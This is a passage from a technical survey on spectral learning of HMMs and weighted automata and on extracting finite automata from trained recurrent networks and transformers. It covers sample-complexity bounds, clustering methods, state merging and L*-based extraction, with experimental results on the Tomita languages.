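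Researchers in several fields had already found versions of the idea and have found more since. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) notes that Hankel methods for HMMs "have been rediscovered many times".

### How many samples it takes

Hsu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the errors over all sequences of length t add up to at most ε if the number of sampled triples is at least of order

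(t²/ε²) × (m/(σ_O² σ_P⁴) + m n₀/(σ_O² σ_P²)) × ln(1/δ).

Here ε is an error, not the empty word. σ_O and σ_P are the m-th largest singular values of O and P₂,₁, which are the smallest ones the learner has to keep. n₀ is the number of common symbols that together make up nearly all of the probability. The size of the full vocabulary doesn't appear, which matters for natural language, where most words are rare.

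The bound can grow rapidly as σ_P shrinks because it depends on the fourth power of σ_P. Consider an HMM with two states that stays in its current state with probability 0.9. One state emits a with probability 0.8 and the other emits b with probability 0.8. Then σ_O is 0.6 and σ_P is 0.144. If both of these emission probabilities drop to 0.6, σ_O falls to 0.2 and σ_P to 0.016, and the first term of the bound becomes 59,049 times as large.

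This is an upper bound, and probably a very pessimistic one. The pair aa has probability 0.322 in the first model and 0.258 in the second, against 0.25 if successive symbols were independent. Detecting the smaller deviation takes about 81 times as many samples as detecting the larger one, not 59,049 times. But the learner must also divide by the deviation once per symbol, and the errors build up along the sequence.

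Ma and Rodu (2023), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, derived the distribution of the error for large samples and checked it by simulation on a three-state HMM. For sequences of 30 symbols, errors in the triples accounted for 70% of the variance and errors in the pairs for 29%. For sequences of 100 symbols, the error was close to its predicted normal distribution with 10,000 training samples but not with 5,000. Extreme errors were common when the training sample was not much larger than the sequence length.

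Predicting the next symbol is less sensitive to estimation errors than computing the probability of a long sequence, because each observed symbol helps correct the estimate of the hidden state. Hsu and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the prediction error stays bounded however long the history is. They assume that every state can emit every symbol and then move to every state with at least some fixed positive probability.

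Both theorems assume that the triples are independent, so they use only the start of each sampled sequence. Most users would rather count all the overlapping triples in one long sequence, but those triples are not independent. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) extends the analysis to this case.

Using longer prefixes and suffixes can raise a block's rank when it is too low, but can also make its singular values smaller. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which each document has one of D hidden topics. Each topic is a probability distribution p over K tokens, from which the document's tokens are drawn independently. With prefixes and suffixes of k tokens, the block's rank is almost surely the smaller of D and the number of ways to choose k tokens when order doesn't matter and repeats are allowed.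 For 50 topics and 10 tokens, single tokens give rank 10, which is too low, while pairs allow up to 55 and so give the full 50.

The paper also gives the singular values, and its formula implies that they add up to the average of ‖p‖²ᵏ over the topics. If ‖p‖² is 0.2 for every topic, the sum for pairs (k = 2) is 0.04. The smallest of the 50 singular values is therefore at most 0.0008, and the learner needs estimates precise enough that their errors don't obscure it.

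### Choosing prefixes and suffixes

The Hsu-Kakade-Zhang algorithm uses single symbols, but the recovery formulas do not require this. On the part-of-speech data with 12 tags, a bigram model, which predicts each tag from the one before, was wrong 66.6% of the time. Balle and colleagues found that a spectral automaton based on single tags did somewhat better with 6 to 8 states than the bigram model did with 13. Adding the most frequent longer sequences as prefixes and suffixes considerably improved the spectral automaton's predictions.

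For statistical purposes, it appears best to add as many rows and columns as possible. *Dimension-free Concentration Bounds on Hankel Matrices for Spectral Learning* (2013) proves that the error of the estimated table hardly depends on its size, so the main reason to leave any out is the time needed to compute the SVD. That time is a serious constraint because it grows roughly with the cube of the table's side.

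*Local Loss Optimization in Operator Models* (2012) proves that cutting enough sampled words at random places gives, with high probability, prefixes and suffixes that reach the full rank. Quattoni, Carreras and Gallé (2017), in *A Maximum Matching Algorithm for Basis Selection in Spectral Learning*, select them more efficiently. Most cells in a table of text are zero, because most combinations of prefix and suffix never occur. Their algorithm finds the largest set of prefix-suffix pairs in which every pair forms a string that occurs in the data and no prefix or suffix is used twice. Each row of the selected block then has a non-zero entry in a different column. This doesn't guarantee full rank, because the numbers could still cancel, but the rank was close to full in their data.

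They tested the method on a character-level model of English newspaper text, using strings of up to five characters. Fewer bits per character mean better predictions.

| Selection | Prefixes | Rank | Seconds to factorise | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 144,378 | not computed | 18,000 | 1.735 |
| matching | 1,661 | 1,612 | 8 | 1.741 |
| random cuts, same size | 1,661 | 739 | 10 | 2.011 |
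| random cuts, seven times the size | 11,627 | 1,114 | 825 | 1.752 |
| all strings of up to 4 characters | 38,314 | 907 | 3,500 | 1.856 |

The method averaged a score of 0.611 on the five natural-language tasks of a 2016 prediction contest with 26 teams. Only the winning recurrent network scored higher, with 0.641.

The methods above treat every cell as equally reliable, although a count of 10,000 has a much smaller relative error than a count of 2. *Weighted Spectral Learning and the Efficiency Sharpening Algorithm* (2014) reports that weighting the cells by their accuracy improves the model.

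### Negative probabilities

The formulas don't guarantee that the outputs are probabilities. The three-state counter above gave −16 for a function that is never negative, and an automaton learned from word frequencies can likewise assign a word a negative probability. The probabilities also may not add up to 1. Balle and colleagues observed this in their experiments, so they couldn't use perplexity, the usual measure for language models, and counted wrong guesses instead.

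*Quantum Tensor Networks, Stochastic Processes, and Weighted Automata* (2020) recounts that no algorithm can decide whether a given set of matrices will produce a negative value on some word, so checking the automaton afterwards isn't possible in general.

Allowing only non-negative entries rules out some legitimate processes. Jaeger's example is the "probability clock", in which the chance of seeing another a rises and falls forever as a run of a's continues. *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2019) notes that a matrix without negative entries has a real largest eigenvalue, which prevents any finite HMM from reproducing the clock. An observable operator model can reproduce the clock with a rotation in three dimensions.

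The simplest correction is to replace negative outputs with 0 and outputs above 1 with 1. Hsu and colleagues point out that for the probabilities of whole sequences this can only reduce the total error, but it doesn't make the probabilities add up to 1. When predicting the next symbol, one can divide by the sum over all symbols to make the values add up to 1, though some may still be negative.

Another approach is to change the model. *Norm observable operator models* keeps one matrix per symbol but computes the probability from the state vector with a nonlinear function that can't return a negative number. *Some improvements of the spectral learning approach for probabilistic grammatical inference* (Gybels, Denis and Habrard, 2014) takes a third approach, using the spectral result as a much better starting point for Baum-Welch. It also recasts the learning problem as a search for a nearby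 low-rank matrix that is still a Hankel matrix, unlike the truncated table above.

Ma and Rodu correct each prediction as the learner makes it. They estimate the average output of each hidden state by clustering the data, and write each prediction as a weighted sum of these averages. The weights should be non-negative and add up to 1. If they don't meet these conditions, the learner replaces them with the nearest weights that do before it processes the next observation, so an error can't grow from step to step. The correction introduces some bias, because the clustering ignores the order of the data, but it greatly reduces the variance.

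In simulations with 100-dimensional observations and 10,000 training points, the uncorrected method predicted poorly in most settings, sometimes worse than always guessing the mean. The corrected version roughly matched Baum-Welch and beat it when the data were very noisy or contained many outliers. With 1,000 dimensions, Baum-Welch failed altogether, while the spectral method worked.

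## Extraction by grouping hidden states

The learners described so far use only a system's outputs. Someone with a trained recurrent network can also read its hidden state after each symbol, and the earliest extraction methods relied on this. If prefixes that reach the same DFA state produce similar hidden vectors, grouping the vectors recovers the states, and running the network on one more symbol recovers the transitions.

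When a network learns a regular language, its reachable hidden states often form clusters that resemble the states of a DFA for that language, though not necessarily the smallest one. Weiss and colleagues recount that Cleeremans and co-authors found this in Elman networks in 1989, soon after that architecture appeared.

### Cutting the state space into cells

Omlin and Giles published the classic extraction method in 1996. They assumed that each hidden unit has a bounded output and that the network is continuous, so nearby vectors stay close together after one more letter. The method works as follows:

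1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. This cuts the space of hidden vectors into cells, which become the states.
2. Start in the cell that contains the initial vector h₀.
3. For each letter, run the network one step from the first vector that reached the cell, and add a transition to the cell where the new vector lands.
4. If that cell is new, explore it in the same way. Otherwise go no further along this path.
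5. Let a cell accept if the network accepts at the first vector that reached it, and minimise the resulting DFA.

There are finitely many cells, so the exploration always ends, and it produces a DFA whatever the network has learned.

With d hidden units there are q^d cells. Omlin and Giles used networks with 8 hidden units, which gives 256 cells for q = 2. With 100 hidden units and q = 2, there are 2^100 cells, or about 10^30. The exploration visits only cells that the network reaches, but the cuts are placed without regard to where the clusters are. If the cuts in ten dimensions pass through one cluster, vectors from a single state can land in as many as 1,024 cells. Minimisation can merge these duplicates, but only after the exploration has finished.

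Cells that are too large can instead merge distinct states. Suppose a network has learned the even-even language perfectly, but its vectors for "even, odd" and "odd, odd" share a cell. The exploration first reaches this cell with the prefix b and computes the cell's transitions from that vector. When ab later leads to the same cell, the exploration treats it as already explored. The result is a three-state automaton that wrongly accepts abb. L* had the same automaton as its second hypothesis, but it received abb as a counterexample and split the state. Omlin and Giles's method has no such step, so it outputs the wrong automaton.

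A test against the network may show that the automaton is wrong, but the method can't use the error to find the cell that needs splitting. According to Weiss and colleagues, people generally run such methods several times with different settings and keep the automaton that scores best, for example on a test set. Their method refines the grouping when a disagreement shows it is too coarse.

### Clustering and the Tomita languages

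Clustering adapts the groups to the hidden vectors that occur. Cechin and co-authors took this approach in 2003. The method runs the network on many words, records the hidden vectors, and applies an algorithm such as k-means, which looks for k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. This gives k groups, however many hidden units the network has. But the user has to choose k before the extraction begins, and two different states can still end up in the same group. Later researchers also built weighted automata from groups of hidden states.

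The usual test set for these methods consists of seven languages that Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982. Tomita 5 is the even-even language.

| Language | Words it contains | States | Accepted words of length N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | only a's | 2 | one |
| Tomita 2 | ab repeated any number of times | 3 | at most one |
| Tomita 3 | every odd run of a's is followed by an even run of b's | 5 | exponentially many, but a vanishing share |
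| Tomita 4 | no aaa | 4 | exponentially many, but a vanishing share |
| Tomita 5 | an even number of a's and of b's | 4 | half of all words if N is even |
| Tomita 6 | the numbers of a's and b's differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | about a third of all words |
| Tomita 7 | b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, where any block may be empty | 5 | polynomially many |

The state counts include a rejecting state that the machine can never leave, where the language needs one. Many papers omit it.

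In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used these languages to compare five types of network. They trained each type from ten random starting points until it classified all the training words correctly. They then applied k-means with every k from 3 to 15, which gave 130 extractions per type and language. To build the transitions, they counted how often each letter led from one cluster to another and kept the most frequent destination.

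Tomita 5 and 6 were the hardest languages. In both, changing any one letter of an accepted word gives a rejected word, so the network's output has to depend on every letter. Only two types of network ever yielded a correct DFA for them: the second-order network, which Omlin and Giles had also used, and a network with a similar but simpler update rule. LSTMs and GRUs yielded none for either language, although they had learned the training words fastest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hidden vectors of LSTMs and GRUs may not form groups that a distance-based method can separate.

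A second-order network multiplies the hidden state by the input instead of adding their contributions. If the input vector has a 1 for the current letter and 0s elsewhere, the network applies a separate matrix for each letter, as a weighted automaton does, and then a function that keeps the values bounded. This may be why such networks suit DFAs so well, since a DFA's transitions can also be written as one matrix per letter.

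Even on the easier languages, high test accuracy didn't guarantee the right automaton. For Tomita 2, the automata extracted from Elman networks classified nearly all the test words correctly, but only about 10% of the automata were exactly right.

### Networks trained to use few states

Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, built the groups into the network so that no clustering is needed after training. The network learns k centres, s₁ to s_k, along with its other parameters. At each step, the usual update produces a vector u. The new hidden state is a weighted average of the centres, where the weight of s_i is proportional to exp(u·s_i/τ) and τ is a "temperature".

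Lowering the temperature puts more of the weight on a single centre. In the limit τ → 0, the hidden state is always one of k vectors. Wang and Niepert proved that the network then behaves exactly like a DFA if it passes only the hidden state from one step to the next. GRUs meet this condition, but LSTMs do not, because they also pass on a second vector, the cell state. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) describes two alternatives to the average. One picks the centre with the largest weight. The other adds random noise to the scores before picking, which amounts to drawing a centre at random according to the weights. Both use smooth approximations so that ordinary training still works.

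To extract a DFA, one runs the network on sample words, records the centre with the largest weight at each step, and keeps the most frequent transitions. Wang and Niepert did this for GRUs with 50 centres and τ = 1. They recovered the minimal DFA for Tomita 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the networks used only as many centres as necessary. They left out Tomita 5 and 6 because an ordinary GRU hadn't learned them within an hour, so the test didn't cover the languages on which clustering had failed.

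The centres can miss most of the information an LSTM stores. Wang and Niepert trained several LSTMs on balanced parentheses, a language that no DFA can recognize, with nesting up to depth 5. They tested them at depth 20 on words of up to 1,000 symbols. An ordinary LSTM had an error rate of 54.3%, compared with 2.0% for a version with five centres whose gates could also read the cell state. Such a network relied mainly on two centres, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and used its cell state to count open parentheses. An automaton extracted from the centres would not include this counter.

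The approach also requires control over training, so it doesn't help someone who wants to inspect an existing network.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start from a tree with one state for every prefix in a list of words. They label each state with the network's verdict on its prefix and attach the network's hidden vector. They then merge two states if both of these conditions hold:

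- The network accepts both prefixes or rejects both.
- The cosine of the angle between their hidden vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number chosen in advance.

The merged state keeps the transitions of both original states. Merging creates loops, so the automaton can classify words longer than any in the list. A final step minimises the automaton.

The hidden vectors provide evidence about which prefixes belong in the same state when the labels don't determine this, and the number of states doesn't have to be set beforehand.

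The choice of κ still matters. For Tomita 2, κ = 0.5 merged too many states and gave an automaton that accepts only the empty word. With κ = 0.01, the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation removed. Setting κ too low is therefore safer than setting it too high.

For some networks, one can justify a particular value of κ. As the weights of an Elman network grow, its hidden units approach 1 or −1. Two different vectors of 1s and −1s with 100 entries differ in at least one entry, so the cosine between them is at most 0.98, and the method would never merge them at κ = 0.01. Trained networks come close to this limit but don't reach it, so the argument is only approximate for them.

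Merrill and Tsilivis trained Elman networks with 100 hidden units on 100,000 words of length 100. They built each tree from 300 words of length 10 and tested the extracted automaton on 1,000 words of up to 50 letters. For Tomita 1 to 6, the automaton agreed with the network on every test word. For Tomita 7, average agreement was 99.62%, and three of five runs gave exactly the right automaton. K-means with 20 clusters did equally well on Tomita 1 to 6, but its agreement on Tomita 7 was 57.35%.

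K-means worked for Tomita 5 and 6 here, which is surprising because it had failed on Elman networks in the 2018 comparison. The training probably explains the difference. The 2018 networks had learned these two languages from words of at most 12 letters, while Merrill and Tsilivis used much longer words, labelled every prefix, and kept training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes.

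They also found direct evidence that the extra training helps extraction. Two networks trained on Tomita 6, one for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and the other for 20, had perfect accuracy, but extraction from the second needed far fewer words. For Tomita 1 to 6, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall as training continued.

### Watching an automaton form

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, used extraction to study how a network arrives at a finite automaton. In their main task, streaming parity, the network reads 0s and 1s and must output whether the number of 1s is odd. A DFA needs two states for this. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on all sequences of up to 10 symbols, and it went on to solve the task for sequences of up to 10,000.

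An automaton was extracted after every epoch by treating two hidden vectors as one state if the distance between them was below a small threshold. The automaton had few states at first, then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training sequence. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led back to an existing state, the error dropped for all sequence lengths at the same time.

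Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by continuity. Suppose that two prefixes require the same outputs whatever follows, and the network already gives the right outputs after one of them. Moving the other prefix's vector closer to that one also moves its outputs closer to the right ones, so training tends to pull the two vectors together. In a simplified model of two nearby vectors, they merge if the required outputs agree after every continuation in the training data and

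C < N × G^(n − m).

Here N is the number of these continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, m is the length of the shorter prefix, and C is a constant that depends on the network. G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks distances, and it is small when the initial weights are small. Because G is below 1, the condition is easier to meet for long prefixes.

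The experiments largely fit this model. In all 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged, both vectors had the same future outputs. Many pairs of short prefixes never merged even though their future outputs were also the same, so the final automaton had far more than two states. Minimising it gave the two-state DFA. When there was too little data or the initial weights were too large, the network still fitted the training data perfectly but kept the tree, and its accuracy on sequences of length 100 was no better than chance. Beyond a sharp boundary, accuracy jumped to 100%.

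Because the threshold was fixed, vectors could have appeared to merge if they had all moved closer together. Van Rossem and Saxe ruled this out by checking that the average distance between vectors never decreased during training. They saw similar behavior on randomly generated tasks with up to seven states. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, they found no clear mergers among the hidden vectors, only in the attention matrix, which determines how much each position draws on the others.

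### Inputs that are real numbers

All these extraction methods require a finite alphabet, but many recurrent networks take measurements as input, which can have infinitely many values. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends state merging to such inputs. Each transition of a lattice automaton carries a box (one interval for each input dimension) instead of a letter.

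The user divides all possible inputs into finitely many classes. The algorithm then builds a prefix tree from recorded runs of the network. Inputs of the same class share a transition, which has a box that grows to cover them all. Each state also has a box, which covers its hidden vectors. To decide whether to merge two states, the algorithm compares the network's outputs for them and measures the angle between the centres of their boxes.

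The user can sometimes tell when the classes are too coarse. If two recorded sequences pass through the same classes but the network accepts one and rejects the other, no automaton with these classes can match the network, and the user can try finer ones. The hidden vectors have no comparable check, and their threshold is still fixed in advance.

Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita languages and on a new version in which numbers from 0 to 10 replace one letter and negative numbers down to −10 replace the other. For both, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on all test sequences and were as small as possible. Extraction took a few seconds. The new languages depend only on the sign of each number, so two classes are enough even though the alphabet is infinite. Real measurements would be a harder test, because the user wouldn't know the right classes beforehand.

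## Extraction by L* queries to a network

A fixed grouping of hidden vectors can be too coarse, and methods that rely on one provide no way to identify which group to split. Weiss and colleagues solved this problem by running L* with the network as the teacher. L* builds the automaton, and a grouping of the hidden vectors only helps to answer equivalence queries. When the automaton and the grouping conflict, the network's classifications show which of them to correct.

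The network answers membership queries directly. For equivalence queries, the method keeps a partition of the hidden space into cells. Omlin and Giles's exploration turns any such partition into a DFA, called the abstraction. The hypothesis from L* and the abstraction are both finite approximations of the network, so an algorithm can compare them, though it can't compare either one with the network itself. If they accept different languages, at least one of them differs from the network.

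### Two kinds of conflict

The comparison explores both automata in parallel. For each path, it tracks the network's hidden vector, the cell containing that vector, and the hypothesis state. When it first reaches a cell, it records the hypothesis state for that cell and extends the path by every letter. When it returns to a cell, it compares the current hypothesis state with the recorded one and does not extend the path.

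Every L* hypothesis is minimal, so different states accept different sets of suffixes. If the abstraction and the hypothesis are equivalent, each cell therefore corresponds to exactly one state. (Several cells may correspond to the same state, because the abstraction can contain duplicates.)

A classification conflict occurs when the network and the hypothesis classify the current path differently. L* then receives the path as a counterexample.

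In a partitioning conflict, two paths w₁ and w₂ lead to the same cell but to different hypothesis states. Some suffix s separates these states, so the hypothesis accepts exactly one of the words w₁s and w₂s, while the abstraction gives both the same verdict. The method runs the network on both words:

- If the network and the hypothesis disagree on either word, that word is a counterexample for L*.
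- If they agree on both, the network treats w₁ and w₂ differently, so their vectors don't belong in one cell. The method splits the cell and starts the exploration again.

If several earlier paths reached the cell, the method tests each against the new path and splits the cell only if no test yields a counterexample. It keeps the partition from one equivalence query to the next.

Omlin and Giles's method failed on the three-cell partition of the even-even network in which "even, odd" and "odd, odd" share a cell. With the same partition, L* begins with its two-state hypothesis. The exploration finds no conflict on ε, a, b, aa or ab, but the hypothesis accepts ba and the network rejects it. L* receives ba as a counterexample, and its next hypothesis is the correct four-state automaton.

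In the second exploration, b and ab lead to the same cell but to different states of the hypothesis. The suffix b separates these states. The network agrees with the hypothesis in accepting bb and rejecting abb, so the partition is wrong. The method splits the shared cell, finds no further conflict, and outputs the correct automaton.

### Convergence is not proof

The method accepts a hypothesis when the exploration ends without a conflict. Weiss and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee that the automaton is equivalent to the network. In the same example, if L* had received bb instead of ba as its first counterexample, its next hypothesis would have been the three-state automaton that wrongly accepts abb. This automaton would pass the comparison with the three cells above, because the abstraction makes the same mistake. The exploration never reads abb, since ab leads to a cell that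 b has already reached.

The risk is greatest at the start, when the partition has a single cell and the first hypothesis reflects only very short words. The method therefore makes the first split aggressive, as described below, and tests extra words before accepting any hypothesis. These are either 100 short random words or one accepted and one rejected example that the user supplies.

Without these precautions, L* usually received no counterexample in the experiments on random languages described below. Average agreement with the networks fell to between 54% and 75%, even for networks that the full method had reproduced exactly.

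### Splitting a cell

For an ordinary split, the method trains a support vector machine (SVM) to separate the vector that caused the conflict from the vectors that reached the cell earlier. An SVM is a classifier that places its boundary, which can be curved, as far as possible from the examples on either side. If some earlier vectors remain on the same side as the vector that caused the conflict, a later conflict can trigger another split.

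Each split divides one cell in two, so it adds one cell regardless of how many hidden units the network has. A decision tree stores the splits, with one cell at each leaf.

For the aggressive first split, the method instead averages the earlier vectors, finds the ten hidden units in which the conflicting vector differs most from this average, and cuts each unit's range halfway between the two values. This gives up to 2^10 = 1,024 cells. In one set of experiments, the final partitions had between 1,029 and 1,035 cells on average, so the support vector machines added only a few.

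### Results on LSTMs and GRUs

Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU with 50 hidden units on each Tomita language. The method extracted the correct automaton from each network in less than a second.

They then generated 30 random minimal DFAs with 5 or 10 states and 3 or 5 letters. For each one, they trained three LSTMs and three GRUs, each with two layers and a hidden size of 50, 100 or 500. Each extraction had a limit of 30 seconds, after which the method returned its last hypothesis. They measured agreement on the training words and on 1,000 random words of each of four lengths, from 10 to 1,000 letters. In every setting where the networks had perfect test accuracy, the extracted automata agreed with them on all these words.

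The table below gives averages for the languages with 10 states and 3 letters, with agreement measured on words of 1,000 letters. For comparison, Weiss and colleagues ran k-means with seven values of k from 1 to 31 and kept the best automaton.

| Network and hidden size | Network's test accuracy | L*: seconds | L*: states | L*: agreement | k-means: seconds | k-means: states | k-means: agreement |
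|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 91% | 31 | 67.8 | 88% | 53 | 6.4 | 67% |
| LSTM, 100 | 99% | 21 | 23.4 | 99% | 63 | 12.0 | 74% |
| LSTM, 500 | 100% | 16 | 10.0 | 100% | 251 | 11.6 | 89% |
| GRU, 50 | 94% | 29 | 76.2 | 92% | 28 | 12.4 | 83% |
| GRU, 100 | 100% | 14 | 23.3 | 100% | 27 | 10.5 | 94% |
| GRU, 500 | 100% | 12 | 10.0 | 100% | 93 | 10.0 | 98% |

The larger networks were easier to extract from because they had learned their languages better. L* adds a state only when the network's answers give evidence for it. Since the extracted automata for a 10-state language averaged 23 states, some of these networks must have deviated from the language, even where their test accuracy rounds to 100%.

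On the languages with 5 states, k-means did about as well as L* for GRUs but was usually much worse for LSTMs. Weiss and colleagues leave the reason open. Omlin and Giles's method, with each hidden unit's range split into two intervals, was impractical. On the networks with hidden size 500 and 10-state languages, it built automata with more than 60,000 states in 500 seconds. These automata lacked so many transitions that they couldn't classify any test word of 50 or more letters.

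The L* method did not finish any extraction for random languages with 10 states and 10 letters, on which networks with hidden sizes of 50 and 100 reached only 74% to 79% test accuracy. For the smaller LSTMs, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average size of the extracted automaton from 116 to 810 states but improved agreement only from 85% to 90%. L* itself was the bottleneck, since an equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, while every 1,000-second run spent at least 314 seconds updating the table after a single counterexample. Weiss and colleagues suggest that a more efficient learner such as TTT would help.

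These networks are all small by current standards, and no alphabet in the experiments had more than 38 letters. L* extends every upper row by each letter of the alphabet, so it would need far more queries for a modern language model with tens of thousands of tokens.

### Random words instead of hidden states

L* with random tests doesn't require access to a network's hidden state. Mayr and Yovine (2018) used this black-box approach in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*. Their algorithm answers each equivalence query with Angluin's random test, so the usual error guarantee applies to any hypothesis that passes.

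Some networks accept languages that no DFA can recognise, so L* might never stop. The algorithm, Bounded-L*, therefore limits the number of states or the length of queries. When it reaches the limit, it returns its last hypothesis, even though this hypothesis has failed its test.

Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box Explainability*, worked out what one can still conclude from a failed test. If k of r random words reveal a disagreement, the error is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

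(ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of r. With δ = 0.05 and 102 words, one disagreement gives a bound of about 7.5% and five give about 22%. The bound is loose, since five disagreements in 102 words is an observed rate of only 5%.

Mayr ran the algorithm on five LSTMs. One of them misclassified 43% of the test words. Twenty runs on this network with a limit of 10 states produced six different automata, but each differed from the network on less than 5% of the test words, so the network had learned a fairly simple wrong rule. On another badly trained network, 20 runs produced 11 different automata with between 4 and 27 states, all with error rates above the 5% target. Mayr considers this variability a key problem for future work.

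### Balanced parentheses

Random testing is simple and often works. Weiss and colleagues found it was enough to extract all seven Tomita languages from their networks, although it took about 10 seconds per language. For three of these languages, the first counterexample in their own method also came from the extra random words.

To test whether the partition is worth using, they compared the two approaches on balanced parentheses. The alphabet consisted of the two parentheses and the letters a to z, and the letters may appear anywhere in a word. No DFA can recognise this language, but a DFA can recognise the balanced words up to any fixed nesting depth. A learner should therefore propose a series of automata, each handling deeper nesting than the last.

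They trained a GRU and an LSTM until both classified every training word correctly, then ran L* on each network twice, for 400 seconds each time. One run used the partition to find counterexamples. The other drew up to 1,000 random words of each length, starting with length 1, until it found a disagreement.

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Counterexamples found | Greatest depth handled | Agreement on training words |
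|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | partition | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random words | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | partition | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random words | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

With the partition, the first counterexample for both networks was )), followed by (()), ((())) and so on, one level deeper each time. Each counterexample took between 1 and 14 seconds to find. The hypotheses grew too, each accepting balanced words to a greater depth than the one before.

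The random search found )) quickly as well. But on the LSTM, it needed 57.5 seconds to find tg(gu()uh) and another 231.5 seconds to find a 24-symbol word with three levels of nesting. The probability that a random six-symbol word is ((())) is about one in 482 million. Words with letters between the parentheses can have the same nesting, but they are rare too. The parallel exploration doesn't depend on such probabilities, because it extends every path that reaches a new cell.

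Sampling from a better distribution can create a different problem. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU language model on words with three kinds of brackets. They turned it into an acceptor that accepts a word if the model gives every token, including the end marker, a probability of at least 0.01. With the partition, L* received short counterexamples and reached its 24th hypothesis after 128 seconds.

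They then drew counterexamples from the language model, which produces plenty of nested brackets. The first had 57 tokens. L* adds every prefix of a counterexample to its table, and it didn't reach a second equivalence query within 400 seconds. When they limited the samples to 10 tokens, L* made 23 hypotheses, but the last one accepted `]]]}`, which the network rejects.

### Misclassified words

For the GRU trained on balanced parentheses, the ninth counterexample was an unbalanced word that the network accepted. The network had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training words and at least 99.9% of its test words. The hypothesis after this counterexample was a tangled automaton that no longer corresponded to any nesting depth. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to peculiarities of its deeply nested training words.

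An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses provided a clearer case. It correctly classified all 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. Searching with the partition yielded seven counterexamples within half a minute. The network had misclassified three of them, accepting 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net although none contains an @. Random testing found no counterexamples in 400 seconds except the example address supplied at the start.

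The network classified the other four words correctly, and the hypothesis did not. A person can recognise an error by the network only if they know the intended language well enough to judge single words.

The extraction was useful even though it failed to produce a good automaton. L* proposed an automaton with 134 states after 178 seconds, but its agreement with the network on the training words was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton can describe what the network learned. They also found simple misclassified words in many other networks that had perfect accuracy on large test sets.

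L* finds such errors because it looks for small automata. As long as the network follows a simple rule, a small hypothesis describes it well. When the network departs from the rule, the departure is likely to appear as a disagreement with the hypothesis, even on words very unlike those in the test set. But L* treats every departure as part of the language, so after a few of them the hypotheses can grow rapidly and L* can become very slow.

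Mayr found a similar error without access to hidden states. An LSTM had learned which sequences of actions are valid in a web shop, and it misclassified only one in 16,000 test sequences. Yet it accepted a sequence in which a customer puts a product in the cart, empties the cart, and then buys. Most of the extracted automata correctly rejected this sequence, although they were meant to reproduce the network.

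### Better tests and cheaper splits

Conformance testing uses the hypothesis to choose test words, instead of choosing them at random or relying on the network's hidden states. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022) applied it to recurrent networks in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had produced, which shows that a better search can refute an automaton that passed an earlier test.

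This approach won a 2023 competition on extracting simple models from recurrent networks and transformers. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, report that five of the eleven networks in the classification track behaved like DFAs with 2 to 9 states. For another network, an 18-state automaton had an error rate of 0.0002% on the hidden validation set, but a stronger test found many counterexamples, and the learned automaton grew substantially as a result. They suspect that this network had learned a regular language imperfectly.

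Other networks in the competition had no small automaton that matched them. For one network, increasing the automaton's size from 200 to 7,708 states only reduced the error rate from 0.12% to 0.075%. For another, L* practically never finished, and letting it run longer didn't produce a better automaton.

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, kept the partition but replaced the support vector machine with a flat boundary that splits a cell halfway between two conflicting vectors. Computing this boundary takes one subtraction and one average instead of training a classifier. Their method also compares the hypothesis with the partition on words in order of length, rather than by parallel exploration.

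They tested it on LSTMs and GRUs with 16 hidden units, trained on the Tomita languages and 20 other regular languages. With a limit of 10 seconds, the automaton agreed with the network on every test word for 25 of 27 LSTMs and 23 of 27 GRUs. The test words had at most 15 letters, so these results are weaker evidence about long words than the 2022 experiments. In 43 of the 54 cases, the last useful change to the automaton or the partition came sooner with flat boundaries than with support vector machines.

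The worst result was for the language of words whose fifth-to-last letter is 1, which has a minimal DFA of 32 states. The LSTM had learned it almost perfectly, but the extraction ran out of time with 28 states and 68% agreement. For Tomita 5, both networks had failed to learn the language, and half of the words they accepted were not in it. The extracted automata still agreed with the networks on every test word, so the method had correctly reproduced what the networks had learned instead.

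*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extends the method beyond recurrent networks to transformers. A Moore machine is an automaton with an output at each state, and that output can be something other than "accept" or "reject".

### Checking a network against a specification

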